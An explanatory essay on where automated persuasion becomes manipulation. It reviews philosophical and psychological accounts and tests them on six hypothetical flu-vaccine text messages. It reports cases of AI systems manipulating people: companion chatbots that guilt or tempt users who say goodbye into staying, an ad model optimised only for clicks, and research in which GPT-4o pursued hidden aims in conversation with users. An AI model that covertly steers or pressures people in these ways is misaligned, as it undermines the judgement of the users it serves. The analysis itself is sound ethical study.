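# When Automated Persuasion and Correction Become Manipulation

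## What are automated persuasive and corrective messages, and where could a line be drawn?

An automated message is one for which software chooses the wording, recipient or timing, whether or not a human approves each copy. Many are trivial, such as a parcel notice or a bank's fraud alert. Persuasive messages aim to change what somebody believes, buys, votes for or does. Corrective messages aim more narrowly to replace a belief the sender considers false with one the sender considers true. People persuade and correct each other all day, and nobody minds most of it. They do mind manipulation, which is influence that works by evading or impairing a person's judgement. It is hard to say where manipulation begins even when one friend pressures another. It is harder with software, because the person who wanted the result may never see the message, and no person may have chosen the words.

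### Five kinds of message

Meta, the owner of Facebook, gives advertisers a tool that rewrites their copy. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov et al., 2025) describes AdLlama, the language model built for it. In the paper's example, a bookshop owner types in "Spend your weekend with a new book! Come visit the bookstore today." The model suggests variations, which the owner can use, edit or ignore. Up to five versions run, and Meta's delivery system favours those that perform best. To train AdLlama, Meta's engineers took pairs of past ads that differed only in their text, marked the one with more clicks per view as better, and trained a second model to score new text accordingly. AdLlama then learned by trial and error to write text that scores well, with penalties for length and for drifting too far from the original model. The engineers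 used clicks because purchases are too rare to give a clean signal, and nothing in the training formula measures whether the text was fair or the reader was glad to have clicked.

Political campaigns use chatbots in a similar way. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reported that Ace Parsi, a Democrat who ran for Congress in West Virginia in 2026, had his team text voters with AI chatbots even though he described himself as "personally pretty against AI." According to a Republican strategist interviewed for NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026), a human nearly always writes and sends the first text, and the AI takes over once the voter replies. The software then writes every reply, in thousands of conversations at once, and records what each voter cares about for use in later messages.

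An automated message can be as simple as a health reminder. A clinic's booking system finds every patient over 65 with no flu vaccination on record and texts each of them a link. The system may not use a language model, but the reminder is still automated because software selects who receives it and when.

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of an automated fact-check from an experiment on conspiracy theories. A participant believed that burning jet fuel could not have melted the steel in the World Trade Center. The experimenters had instructed GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, to weaken that belief. Its reply accepted the true part of the argument, that jet fuel burns at up to 1,000 degrees Celsius and steel melts at around 1,500. It then added what the participant had left out, that steel can fail without melting and has already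 lost about half its strength at 650 degrees.

The last kind comes from companion apps, which sell chatbots as friends or romantic partners. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examines how popular companion apps respond when a user says goodbye. Some replies were along the lines of "You're leaving already?" Others tempted the user to stay, for example by offering a selfie. The paper calls this a dark pattern, which is an interface design that tricks or pressures users into choices they would not otherwise make.

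### Who decides, and who answers for it

Each of these messages involves four decisions: what it is for, what words it uses, who gets it, and when. Software may make any combination of them. The clinic's system chooses the recipients and timing, while a human sets the text. The bookshop's owner can veto the wording. Advertisers hand over more decisions on Advantage+, Meta's suite of automated campaign tools. According to Rijo's *Explaining Advantage+* (2026), the advertiser supplies an objective, a budget, a country and some material, and the system decides who sees which version, where and at what price.

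A sensible rule is that people are responsible for a decision they could have arranged differently, even if software made it. Responsibility for the goal is easy to assign, because people set it in all five examples, but there are often two goals. The bookshop wants customers, while Meta's engineers trained AdLlama to raise clicks, and the engineers are responsible for choosing clicks. *Artificial Influence* (2023) reports that the designers of Xiaoice, a companion chatbot first developed by Microsoft, optimised it for the number of conversational turns per session. They are responsible for that choice too. If a system built to that target starts producing messages that plead with users to stay, the company is responsible for them even though no employee wrote them.

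Responsibility for a message's wording is harder to assign. If a person approves each text, that person is responsible for what it says. No one reads a campaign chatbot's replies before they go out, so responsibility falls on the campaign that deployed it in the candidate's name and on the vendor that trained and tested it. A clinic that messages its own list is responsible for the choice of recipients. On a platform like Meta's, the advertiser is responsible for the limits it sets on the audience, and the platform is responsible for whom its system selects within those limits.

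Timing is easy to overlook, but it can change what a message does. An offer to show someone a selfie may be casual chat during a conversation, but a way to keep them from leaving if it comes right after they say goodbye. Whoever set the system to respond to goodbyes this way is responsible for that. Possibly nobody did, and the system learned the pattern from data. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) discusses an algorithm that tries many variations of an interface and keeps those that increase a target behaviour. It could easily settle on features that we would call manipulative if a human had chosen them on purpose. One reply the entry considers is to blame a designer who took too little care to prevent this. That seems right about blame and fits the rule above, but it leaves open whether the message itself was manipulation.

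### The basic terms

Influence is the broadest term. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) defines it as changing an agent's beliefs or behaviour, which covers everything from a lecture to a mugging.

Rational persuasion is influence through reasons and evidence that the recipient can examine and reject. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), by a team at Google DeepMind, adds that such persuasion succeeds only if the evidence survives the person's scrutiny. The team's experiments are based on this contrast between rational persuasion and manipulation.

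Coercion removes options or makes the penalty for choosing them so severe that no reasonable person would. A nudge mostly leaves the options and their drawbacks unchanged but changes how they appear, as when a cafeteria manager puts the fruit at eye level.

Manipulation evades or impairs a person's judgement, but its exact definition is disputed, even among technical papers. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) describes it as exploiting weaknesses in how people form judgements, often covertly. Jones and Bergen make covertness part of the definition, which seems to exclude an open guilt trip.

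Deception is influence through a false belief, and Jones and Bergen, like the DeepMind team, treat it as a kind of manipulation. The DeepMind team's definition requires the deceiver to cause the false belief deliberately. Jones and Bergen don't require intent, because language models produce plausible falsehoods that nobody planned. If a campaign chatbot gives a voter the wrong polling date by mistake, it has deceived the voter under Jones and Bergen's definition but not under the DeepMind team's.

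The boundaries between these categories are unclear. A nudge can simply make information clearer, or it can rely on a cognitive bias. For example, some evidence suggests that patients choose an operation more readily when they hear that 90 per cent survive it than when they hear that 10 per cent die. Philosophers have not agreed on which psychological mechanisms make a nudge manipulative. The limits of rational persuasion are also unclear. Someone can select only the facts that suit their case without telling a lie, and Jones and Bergen doubt that there is a bright line here. Bengio and colleagues likewise report that researchers disagree about how to separate harmful manipulation from legitimate influence.

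### Intent, process, outcome

A threshold for manipulation could rest on what the sender intended, on how the message works on the reader (a process test), or on the change or harm that follows (an outcome test).

People ordinarily judge each other by intent, but intent is hard to apply to software. In 2022 a Google engineer, Blake Lemoine, came to believe after long conversations with the company's chatbot LaMDA that it was sentient. Google did not want to convince anyone of that. Judging the case by the company's intent alone would reveal nothing wrong, and judging it by the chatbot's intent would require first settling whether a language model can have any. Jones and Bergen describe looking at behaviour and training instead. If a model misleads when misleading earns a reward and tells the truth when it doesn't, that pattern can largely take the place of intent.

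A process test requires a theory of the recipient's mind, though not the sender's, because one must say what sound judgement looks like before one can say that a message impaired it. The test has the advantage of applying to attempts that fail. Akbulut and colleagues hold that manipulation always does harm as a process, because it disrespects the person's deliberation. Whether it also does harm as an outcome depends on whether the person's belief or behaviour changed and whether the change went against their interests.

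The line could be drawn by outcome, which appeals to anyone who has to prove a case. The EU's AI Act, for example, prohibits manipulative techniques only where they cause significant harm or are likely to. But an outcome test misses failed attempts at manipulation, as well as well-meant manipulation that leaves the target better off.

Outcome, process and intent can lead to different judgements of the same sentence. A surgeon who sincerely believes an operation is the best option tells a patient that it has a 90 per cent survival rate, knowing that patients agree more readily when they hear this than when they hear that 10 per cent die. The patient agrees and recovers, so the outcome is good. The process is at least suspect, because the surgeon chose the wording to persuade rather than to explain. *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) argues more generally that a desirable goal does not justify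 a process that bypasses reasoning or consent. The surgeon intends both to help the patient and to use the framing effect, so anyone who proposes an intent test has to say which intention counts.

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) points out that rational persuasion can also lead to harm, for instance when people lack access to all the important information. A chatbot meant to improve users' health might give accurate reasons for taking up running to someone with an undiagnosed heart condition, who is then harmed by the exercise.

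So some writers combine the tests. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) proposes four axes: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. An incentive exists if changing the person would help a system meet its objective, as it might for a recommender system if more predictable users were easier to keep engaged. Incentives can be easier to establish than intent, because they depend on how people built the system and what they rewarded it for.

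How one combines the tests matters as much as which tests one uses. If a message counts as manipulative only when its intent, process and outcome are all bad, innocent messages will seldom be mislabelled, but many manipulative ones will be missed. If any one of the three is enough, few manipulative messages will be missed, but many innocent ones will be mislabelled. A court about to impose a fine has reason to require all three. A developer checking a model before release has reason to rely on process alone, because it can observe little except the model's behaviour.

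### One vaccine, six messages

Suppose a health service texts its adult patients every autumn about the flu vaccine. Its staff set the goal, which is to get more people vaccinated, and they sincerely believe that vaccination is good for the people they write to. Software composes and sends the texts, and no human reads them first. Patients can ignore the message or say no, and their care stays the same. The service could send any of these:

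- **Version A, accurate facts.** "The flu vaccine is free at your clinic this month. It lowers your risk of serious illness, though some vaccinated people still catch flu. The commonest side effect is a sore arm."
- **Version B, facts with a pre-booked appointment.** The text gives the facts in version A and adds: "We have booked you in for Tuesday at 10.20. Reply CANCEL if you don't want the appointment, or CHANGE for another time."
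- **Version C, an accurate but emotional story.** "Maria, 58, put off her flu vaccine last winter. She spent eleven days in hospital and missed her daughter's wedding. Book yours here." Maria is a real patient, every detail is true, and she agreed to the use of her story.
- **Version D, a false claim of scarcity.** "Your clinic is running out of flu vaccine. Book today or you may miss out." The clinic has plenty.
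- **Version E, wording fitted to inferred anxiety.** "If worry about flu keeps you awake at night, ten minutes at the clinic this week could put your mind at rest." The software has inferred from this patient's questions to the service's online symptom checker that she is anxious about illness. Her calmer neighbour gets version A.
- **Version F, a bot posing as a fellow patient.** "Hi, I'm Sam, I go to your clinic too. I was in two minds about the flu jab but had mine on Monday and it was fine. Are you getting yours?" Sam is a chatbot, and will answer if the patient writes back.

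Any of the six versions can become a corrective message. For patients who believe that the jab itself gives people flu, the software could add one true sentence: "The injected vaccine contains no live virus, so it cannot give you flu."

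## What makes an influence manipulative?

Most people would object to version D of the vaccine message, which invents a shortage, and hardly anyone would object to version A. Philosophers have tried to define the difference in a way that also classifies the messages in between. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates the question of how to identify manipulation from the question of when and why it is wrong. Someone who defines manipulation as "wrongful influence" still has the harder task of working out which influences are wrongful. Robert Noggle, who wrote the entry, also defends one of the rival accounts.

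### Hidden influence

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) gives the dominant account of manipulation in writing on technology. It defines online manipulation as using information technology to covertly influence someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. An influence is covert if the person is not aware of it and could not easily become aware of it.

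Much of the account's appeal comes from its contrast with coercion. A woman who hands over her purse at gunpoint knows what is happening and can explain why she did it. Her judgement is sound, but all her options are bad. Someone steered by a hidden influence can't give that explanation, because she doesn't know what moved her. The patient who agreed to surgery after hearing the survival rate, for example, probably never suspects that the framing affected the decision.

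Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, argues that manipulation need not be hidden. He imagines Zaire, an expert in targeted advertising who has no plans for children. As her thirtieth birthday approaches, she sees more and more ads for baby products. She knows why she is getting them and that the advertisers want her money. She does her best to ignore them, but the ads still make her doubt her decision. A defender of the hidden-influence account could reply that Zaire understands the targeting in general but cannot observe what each ad does to her feelings. That reply saves the account, but it implies that nearly all advertising is covert, since few people can observe what any ad does to their feelings.

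Klenk also objects to making manipulation depend on whether the target notices. Susser and his co-authors hold that, strictly speaking, manipulation has succeeded only if the target remains unaware. Suppose a car salesman plays on a buyer's pride by asking what her colleagues would think of her in that car, and she sees through it. Klenk finds it odd that her alertness should determine whether he manipulated her. This seems less odd than Klenk suggests, because people often say that somebody tried to manipulate them and failed. He is more convincing when he worries that, if manipulation disappears whenever targets notice it, governments will be tempted to train the public to spot it instead of restraining the senders.

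### Tricks and mistakes

Noggle's *Manipulative Actions* (1996) begins with cases that seem to have little in common. In one, students of the psychologist B. F. Skinner supposedly paid attention to him only when he stepped towards the door, until he was lecturing from the hallway. Others involve lying, tempting or playing on emotions. Noggle connects them by proposing that beliefs, desires and emotions all have standards. A belief should be true, an emotion should fit the situation, and attention should go to whatever matters most for the choice. In his view, to manipulate someone is to try to make them fall short of these standards.

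Iago does all of this to Othello, who ends up with false beliefs, groundless suspicions and unjustified jealousy. The account also covers people who say nothing false, such as someone who makes a small risk seem enormous by talking about nothing else.

Whether an influence is manipulative can depend on whose standards are used to judge it. Noggle uses those of the person doing the influencing, by analogy with lying, which depends on what the speaker believes to be true. On this view, an activist who is sincerely terrified of vaccines does not manipulate anyone by spreading that terror. Other philosophers prefer objective standards, under which the activist may well be manipulating people. But under those standards, a health service that gives patients an honest but mistaken reassurance about a side effect also comes uncomfortably close to manipulating them.

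The account has more trouble with pressure. In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Klenk describes Mark, a terrible cook, who tells his wife Carola that he will hurt himself unless she eats the lunch he made. This looks like a clear case of manipulation, even though Carola need not believe anything false and, if Mark means what he says, her alarm is appropriate.

Noggle's 2025 book, *Manipulation: Its Nature, Mechanisms, and Moral Status*, responds with the Mistake Account. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, he now argues that manipulative pressure works by getting people to act against their better judgement, which philosophers call akrasia. On this view, giving in is a mistake, just as believing a falsehood is, so a single definition can cover both tricks and pressure. The account works well for a teenager who smokes because her friends push her to, even though she thinks she shouldn't.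 It works less well for a father who buys his son a phone after weeks of nagging because he decides that a quiet house is worth the money. His decision is reasonable, so either the nagging was not manipulation or manipulation does not require a mistake.

### Too little reflection, or too much pressure

Cass Sunstein, the legal scholar who introduced the idea of a nudge with Richard Thaler, defines an action as manipulative to the extent that it does not sufficiently engage or appeal to someone's capacity for reflection and deliberation (quoted in Klenk). Under this definition, manipulation comes in degrees. The definition is attractive for judging software because it doesn't require guessing what the sender was thinking.

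Many innocent influences involve no reflection, which is a problem for Sunstein's definition of manipulation as influence that does not sufficiently engage reflection. A passenger who shouts "Look out!" gives the driver no time to deliberate. Noggle's example in the Stanford Encyclopedia is dressing up for a job interview. A good suit worn on one day is poor evidence of what somebody is like to work with, but few people would call wearing it manipulation. Sunstein can answer that these influences engage reflection sufficiently for the occasion, since a driver about to hit something needs none and a patient considering surgery needs a lot. But then the definition depends on what counts as sufficient, and Klenk objects that deciding this requires a separate theory of appropriate influence. Sunstein himself doubts that any precise definition can capture the ordinary concept, but he thinks an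 approximate one is enough for the legal right he proposes against certain forms of manipulation.

An older account comes from medical ethics. In their 1986 history of informed consent, Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a physician who makes clear that he will be upset if his patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced that she needs it, but takes it to stay on good terms with him. He has neither persuaded her with reasons nor coerced her, since she could have refused, although it would have been awkward. Faden, Beauchamp and King place manipulation between persuasion and coercion. Their account handles nagging, sulking and emotional blackmail better than the hidden-influence and trickery accounts do.

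However, that middle ground also contains many other kinds of influence, including the interview suit. Klenk's *The Rise of Digital Manipulation* (2024) adds that its boundaries shift, since psychologists use "persuasion" for almost any influence while philosophers reserve it for argument. Manipulation doesn't require pressure either, because a good con artist never needs it. Most philosophers who write about manipulative pressure therefore treat it as only one form of manipulation. Joel Rudinow (1978) added that pressure is manipulative only if it targets a supposed weakness that will make the person unable to resist. That condition excludes an employer who offers overtime pay but still includes Mark.

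### Indifference to reasons

Klenk thinks philosophers have spent too long on what manipulators try to do and should look at what they don't bother to do. In his definition, someone acts manipulatively if two things are true:

- they aim to get a person to do, think or feel something by some method;
- they disregard whether that method shows the person any reasons for it.

Klenk first called this carelessness. In *Rethinking Manipulation* (2024) he switched to "indifference", because many manipulators plan with great care. In Klenk's view, a picture or a display of emotion can show someone reasons, just as an argument can, if it helps the person recognise and act on them.

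The account covers Mark, who would say whatever got the lunch eaten, and the advertisers who target Zaire. It also covers a politician whom Klenk borrows from the philosopher Moti Gorin. She gives voters excellent arguments for protecting the environment, but she doesn't care about it and uses the arguments only to win votes. The voters reason well and reach a sound conclusion. Klenk still considers her a manipulator, because she would have used any other method that worked equally well.

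This seems to me the account's hardest case, because it is difficult to say how she impaired the voters' judgement, though they might reasonably resent her insincerity. Klenk can soften the result by pointing out that he does not use "manipulation" as a criticism. In his sense, parents manipulate small children constantly and often do nothing wrong.

The same breadth is also a problem for software. If AdLlama, Meta's ad-writing model, chose a sentence only because of clicks, the sentence could count as manipulative even if it is plain, accurate and useful to the reader. Klenk acknowledges the problem and says a key challenge is to avoid classifying too much generative AI as manipulative.

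### A concept without a sharp border

Cohen's *The Concept and Ethics of Manipulation* (2025) offers a theory of manipulation that does without a strict definition. As the Stanford Encyclopedia summarises it, Shlomo Cohen argues that no set of necessary and sufficient conditions fits all the cases. What connects them is a metaphor, that of operating a person like a mechanism. The metaphor fits better the more of these features an influence has:

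- the influencer intends to work the person like a mechanism;
- the influence operates by getting into the person's head;
- it exploits psychological vulnerabilities;
- it is not transparent;
- it has effects the person does not want;
- it departs from what one would expect in the situation.

This explains how a guilt trip and a confidence trick can both be manipulation without sharing any single feature, and why people argue about the cases in the middle, since manipulation has no exact starting point. The main objection is that Cohen includes too much. He counts it as manipulation when someone calms another person's insecurities by non-rational means so that the two can get along, but people who use the word as an accusation would not call that manipulation.

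The bioethicist Anne Barnhill argues that, for many practical purposes, one can identify the specific feature of an influence that prompted the complaint and ask whether influence of that kind is a problem, without settling the definition of manipulation. Someone reviewing the vaccine messages could use Cohen's list to do this without accepting his theory.

### Guilt trips, true stories and good intentions

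Barnhill also gives the best-known case of open manipulation, which Klenk quotes. Janice has booked a holiday in New York. Her father, Mike, thinks the city is too dangerous, and over a weekend he repeatedly tells her that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes. He knows this will make her feel terribly guilty, and he thinks she should feel guilty. She cancels the trip.

Nothing about this is hidden, so under the hidden-influence account Mike has not manipulated her. Noggle's original account does not count this as manipulation either, because Mike believes that extreme guilt is the right response and so, by his own standards, he has not induced a faulty emotion. If the standards are objective, the answer depends on whether her guilt is out of proportion. The pressure account does count this as manipulation, and Klenk's does too if Mike keeps repeating himself because it works.

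Part of what Mike says is a real reason, though. The trip worries him, and a considerate daughter might want to know that. But once he has told her, repeating it nine more times adds pressure without telling her anything new. A chatbot that keeps pleading with a user who has said goodbye does the same, and announcing the tactic in advance would not reduce the pressure.

Emotional appeals are harder to classify. Jennifer Blumenthal-Barby, another bioethicist, gives the example of graphic portrayals of the dangers of smoking. These may not tell smokers anything new, and they work through fear or disgust, yet they are not obviously manipulative. Sunstein's definition doesn't clearly settle the case, because a shocking picture can either replace reflection or start it. Noggle's standards work better here, since smoking is dangerous and fear of it is therefore appropriate. The Stanford Encyclopedia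 warns that this reasoning can become circular, because deciding which emotions are appropriate is close to the original question of what makes an influence manipulative.

With flu, at least, we can check the emotion against facts. If many unvaccinated patients of Maria's age become as ill as she did, version C helps readers grasp a risk that a percentage might not convey. But if the software picked the worst case from thousands, version C could leave readers far more afraid than the risk justifies, even if every word is true.

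Influence may be manipulative even when it is for the target's own good. In the encyclopedia's example, Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner but is now tempted to go back, and her friend Irving uses a manipulative tactic to stop her. Many people would say that he did the right thing, but that it would have been better to find another way. If so, the benefit justified his tactic, but it was still manipulation.

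Barnhill largely accepts Noggle's account, but her definition adds that the person must fall short of the ideals in ways that are typically or likely not in their self-interest. That condition is hard to apply, as Version D shows. Getting vaccinated probably benefits the patient, but believing false claims about shortages typically doesn't benefit anyone, and a patient who learns to distrust the clinic may ignore a real warning later.

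Researchers who study language models have begun to separate whether an influence is manipulative from whether its goal is good. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) had 1,035 people discuss everyday questions with GPT-4o. In some conversations the model had a hidden aim that would harm the user, and in others a hidden aim meant to help. The researchers classed both as manipulative conditions. Under their taxonomy, one first decides whether an influence is manipulation and then whether it is wrong.

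### Is manipulation always wrong?

Few philosophers think manipulation is absolutely wrong. If it were, an interrogator who could make a terrorist reveal where a bomb is by playing on her emotions would have to let it go off. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes two weaker positions.

One position is that manipulation is always *pro tanto* wrong, meaning that it always counts against an action but other considerations can outweigh it. An interrogator may then be justified in manipulating someone, but should use an honest method if one would work equally well. The other position is that manipulation is only *presumptively* wrong, so in some situations the presumption fails and there is no wrong to outweigh. A footballer who fakes a pass does nothing wrong, because misdirection is part of the game. Marcia Baron combines the two positions. She holds that there is always a presumption against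 manipulation, which circumstances sometimes cancel and sometimes only outweigh.

Baron's view seems the most useful for the vaccine messages. Nothing cancels the presumption against version D, since patients have not agreed to a game in which their clinic bluffs. In a severe epidemic, the lives at stake might outweigh that presumption. Even then, the service would need to show that the honest messages in versions A and B would not be enough.

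In *How to Think about the Basic Moral Status of Manipulation*, Cohen rejects the presumption itself, arguing that no feature people usually object to, such as deception, exploitation or disrespect for autonomy, is present in every case. He also calls manipulation a "social lubricant" that helps people cooperate when rational persuasion would fail or backfire. Some of this disagreement is about what counts as manipulation. If calming a nervous guest counts, then much manipulation is harmless. The argument is also much stronger for friends than for institutions. Patricia Greenspan has suggested that manipulation is wrong when it violates the terms of a relationship, and patients rely on a clinic to tell them the truth about their health.

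People disagree about why manipulation is wrong when it is. *Evaluating Manipulation* (2025) gives two grounds. The Kantian ground is that manipulation deprives people of agency and insults their dignity. The welfarist ground is that it replaces people's choices with those of outsiders, who usually know less about their lives. The health service knows more about flu than most of its patients, but it may not know that one of them faints at the sight of needles and another has an exam the next morning.

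Sophie Gibert denies that manipulation is wrong in itself. She argues that wrongful manipulation always infringes some other right, and is wrong only because it does. On her view, a critic of version E would have to name the right infringed, perhaps a right to privacy, rather than just call the message manipulative. The debate continues. De Marco and Davies, in *Journal of Practical Ethics new content alert*, announced an exchange between Noggle and Cohen for September 2026, with commentaries by four other philosophers in March 2027.

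### Manipulation without a manipulator

Many of these definitions involve an intention, which makes them difficult to apply to software. But even people can manipulate without a conscious plan. Kate Manne describes Joan, who sends extravagant gifts to relatives who neglect her. The gifts make the relatives feel guilty and seem meant to, although Joan doesn't consciously intend this. Baron argues that wanting a result and being reckless about how one gets it is enough for manipulation. These cases show only that the intention can be weak or unconscious, but a booking system may have none at all.

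**Locating the intention in people.** The simplest solution is to look for the intention in whoever designed or deployed the system. This works for version F if a staff member told the chatbot to pose as a patient called Sam. It works less well if nobody planned the tactic. One can extend the account to cover careless designers, but then whether a message is manipulative depends on how careful the company was. Suppose two companion apps learn to send the same desperate plea when a user says goodbye. One company tested its app thoroughly and missed the problem, while the other never looked for it. The second company deserves more blame, but users of both apps receive the same message and may feel the same pull.

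Another approach is to treat what a system optimises for as a substitute for intention. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, by Micah Carroll and colleagues, suggests that a system manipulates if it acts *as if* it were pursuing an incentive to change a person intentionally and covertly. This definition doesn't require deciding whether the system has a mind. Jones and Bergen's test, which looks at whether a behaviour follows the reward, could provide evidence of whether a system acts this way.

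The test requires access to the system, which a patient or user seldom has. The definition also includes covertness, so it has the same difficulty with open manipulation as the account of Susser and his colleagues. For example, a companion app that begs a user to stay may be pursuing an incentive openly.

Some philosophers reserve the full concept of manipulation for beings with intentions. The Stanford Encyclopedia cites one proposal that machines manipulate only in a looser sense, and another that their influence is merely "manipulation-like". These descriptions may be right, but they don't help much in deciding whether to allow a machine's message.

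In *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* (2024), Klenk argues that manipulation requires a purpose but not an intention. An influence can be non-accidental because of its function, even if nobody intended the particular effect. A website that makes a subscription hard to cancel has the function of keeping customers locked in, and YouTube's recommender system has the function of keeping people watching. Klenk considers such a recommender manipulative because its choice of video is not based on whether the video would show the viewer reasons to watch it. A misprint that frightens patients into booking would not count as manipulation, because it does not have the function of frightening them.

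Klenk's account fits a system that pursues one measurable target. It is harder to apply to a language model trained for accuracy, helpfulness and results all at once. If such a model tells a patient the true benefits of a vaccine, its choice comes partly from its training for accuracy and partly from its training to increase bookings. The model is then only partly indifferent to reasons, but Klenk treats manipulation as all or nothing. A version of his account that allowed degrees would suit these systems better.

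Klenk's idea of function seems the most promising way to classify a message when no human chose the tactic, though it does not settle who is to blame.

### The accounts applied to the six messages

The table applies the accounts to the vaccine messages. It assumes that patients see only the text, that Maria's illness was fairly typical for unvaccinated people her age, and that the service uses version E because anxious patients respond to it.

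| Account | A: facts | B: pre-booked | C: true story | D: false scarcity | E: inferred anxiety | F: bot as patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | No | Borderline | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| As-if intent and covertness | No | Borderline | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Trickery or mistake | No | Rarely | No | Yes | If it feeds excessive worry | Yes |
| Too little reflection | No | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly |
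| Pressure | No | Slight | No | Yes | Slight | Slight |
| Indifference to reasons | Depends on why chosen | Probably | Depends on why chosen | Yes | Probably | Yes |
| Cohen's cluster | Barely | Weakly | Weakly | Strongly | Strongly | Strongly |

Version D is manipulative under every account because it combines a lie with a threat of missing out. This agreement depends on the claim being a tactic. If the clinic's stock database wrongly showed empty shelves and the software passed on the error, patients would still end up with a false belief and feel rushed. But nobody would have used the shortage to pressure them, and under most of the accounts the message would no longer count as manipulation.

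The accounts differ slightly more on Version F. Patients might think carefully about what Sam tells them, so the message does engage their reflection, but the testimony they reflect on is invented. Version F fully meets Sunstein's definition of manipulation only if engaging someone's reflection "sufficiently" includes giving them honest material. The trickery account classifies it as manipulative without that addition.

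For Klenk, whether version A is manipulative depends on how the software selected it, even though the message looks safe. If the service chose the facts because patients need them to decide, the message is not manipulative. If the software tried all six versions and settled on the facts only because they produced the most bookings, the message is manipulative, since the software was as indifferent to reasons as Gorin's politician. The patient receives the same text either way, so Klenk's account is useful for auditing a system but nearly useless for judging a single message on its own. Klenk would judge version C the same way, whereas the others look at what Maria's story does to the reader.

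The disagreement over version B arises because the booking works in two ways. It helps patients who want the vaccine by saving them effort, but it also relies on inertia, since some patients who would never have booked will let the appointment stand. Patients can see the appointment but may not notice how strongly it influences them, so it is unclear whether the booking is manipulative on the hidden-influence account. Noggle would find a mistake only in patients who think they should cancel and don't. The philosopher Claudia Mills distinguishes changing someone's situation from changing how they think about it, and calls only the second "manipulation". The booking mostly changes the situation, by making it easier to attend.

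The accounts disagree most about Version E. The patient can read every word, but she can't see that the software inferred her anxiety. For Susser and his colleagues, this is close to a perfect example of manipulation because the method is hidden and targets a weakness. For Noggle, the answer depends on how the message affects her worry. If she already fears flu far more than the risk warrants, a text that reminds her of lying awake may make the fear worse. If the text calms her and she gets a vaccine she has good reason to want, it is hard to say what mistake it led her to make. Klenk would ask whether the software chose the wording because relief from worry is a real benefit to her, or only because it gets worried people to book.

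## What does psychology say an informed choice requires?

A process test of manipulation needs an account of sound judgement. Medicine has long needed one too, because doctors must obtain valid consent before they operate. In 2001 the health psychologist Theresa Marteau and two colleagues proposed a questionnaire for women deciding about prenatal screening, with eight questions on knowledge and four on attitude. By their definition, a woman's choice is informed if she knows the main facts and acts in line with her own attitude to screening. A woman who knows the facts and dislikes screening therefore makes an informed choice if she declines it, even if the clinic wants her to accept.

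However, the test does not cover pressure or haste. A fuller account requires that the person has the relevant facts, understands them, has the time and capacity to weigh them, is free of pressure, and stands by the choice later.

### Measuring the parts

Whether someone has the facts is the easiest part of an informed choice to check, because a reviewer can compare the message with a list of what a patient would want to know. Version A of the vaccine text gives the benefit, its limits and the most common side effect, while Version C gives only Maria's story. People can also miss facts that are available to them, so experimenters sometimes move a term behind an extra click and count how many people decide without seeing it.

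Researchers measure understanding by asking comprehension questions or having patients explain the information in their own words. Patients with a good memory can do well on both without understanding the information. A stricter check is to give the same fact in two forms, such as a survival rate and a death rate. If people choose differently depending on the form, at least some of them haven't fully grasped what the number means for them.

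Time and capacity are harder to ask about, so psychologists usually vary them. They set a deadline, or make people remember a string of digits while deciding, and see how the choices change. Questionnaires can also measure "need for cognition", or how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. When a patient's capacity is in doubt, doctors use structured interviews to test whether she can reason about the options and apply them to her own case.

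Researchers usually measure pressure by asking people how much they felt. In an experiment that Strahilevitz (2022) presented to California's privacy regulator, people who had just gone through an online sales pitch rated how free they had felt to refuse on a seven-point scale. This measure misses pressure that people didn't notice.

To test whether people stand by a choice, researchers can ask some weeks later whether they regret it, or offer them a chance to change it. But people often talk themselves into liking what they have chosen, and they may still be misled by the original message. Researchers can instead record what people value before they choose, then count the choices that conflict with those values.

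A patient can pass some of these tests and fail others. Someone who gets version B may know and understand everything about the vaccine, feel no pressure, and still keep the appointment out of inertia.

### When a message escapes scrutiny

Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed the elaboration likelihood model in the 1980s to explain why the same message persuades different people for different reasons. "Elaboration" is their word for thinking about the content of a message. People who are able and motivated to think take the central route. They weigh the arguments, and the attitudes they form this way tend to last. People who lack the ability or motivation take the peripheral route and rely on cues, such as whether the sender is an expert or how many arguments there are. The two routes are the ends of a continuum, and most people are somewhere in between.

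In a 1981 experiment, Petty, Cacioppo and Rachel Goldman had students listen to a proposal for a compulsory exam before graduation. Some students heard that it might start the following year, and others that it was ten years off. The arguments were either strong or weak, and came from either a high-school class or a commission chaired by a Princeton professor. Students who might have to take the exam responded mainly to the quality of the arguments, while the others responded mainly to the source. The model predicts that readers won't scrutinize a message when they are distracted, know little about the subject or don't much care. For example, a patient who glances at a flu text on the bus may notice little except that it came from her clinic.

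Dual-process theories apply a similar idea to thinking in general. They distinguish fast, automatic judgement from slow, effortful reasoning. Daniel Kahneman popularised these as System 1 and System 2. The fast answer stands unless something prompts the person to check it. So people will probably not scrutinise a message that, like the false shortage in version D, makes one answer feel obvious and leaves little time to reconsider.

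The persuasion knowledge model, which Marian Friestad and Peter Wright published in 1994, holds that people learn over a lifetime how salespeople, advertisers and relatives try to influence them. Once they recognise a tactic, they interpret it differently, so a compliment from a shop assistant becomes part of the sales pitch. The model predicts that a message will escape scrutiny when people neither recognise the tactic nor suspect the motive. Margaret Campbell and Amna Kirmani found in 2000 that people busy talking to a flattering salesperson were less likely to suspect an ulterior motive than people who only watched. The model is also the main reason to expect labels on AI-written text to make a difference.

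Version F shows why more than one model is useful. A patient may take the central route and read Sam's message very carefully, but she could become suspicious only if she knew something about how chatbots are used.

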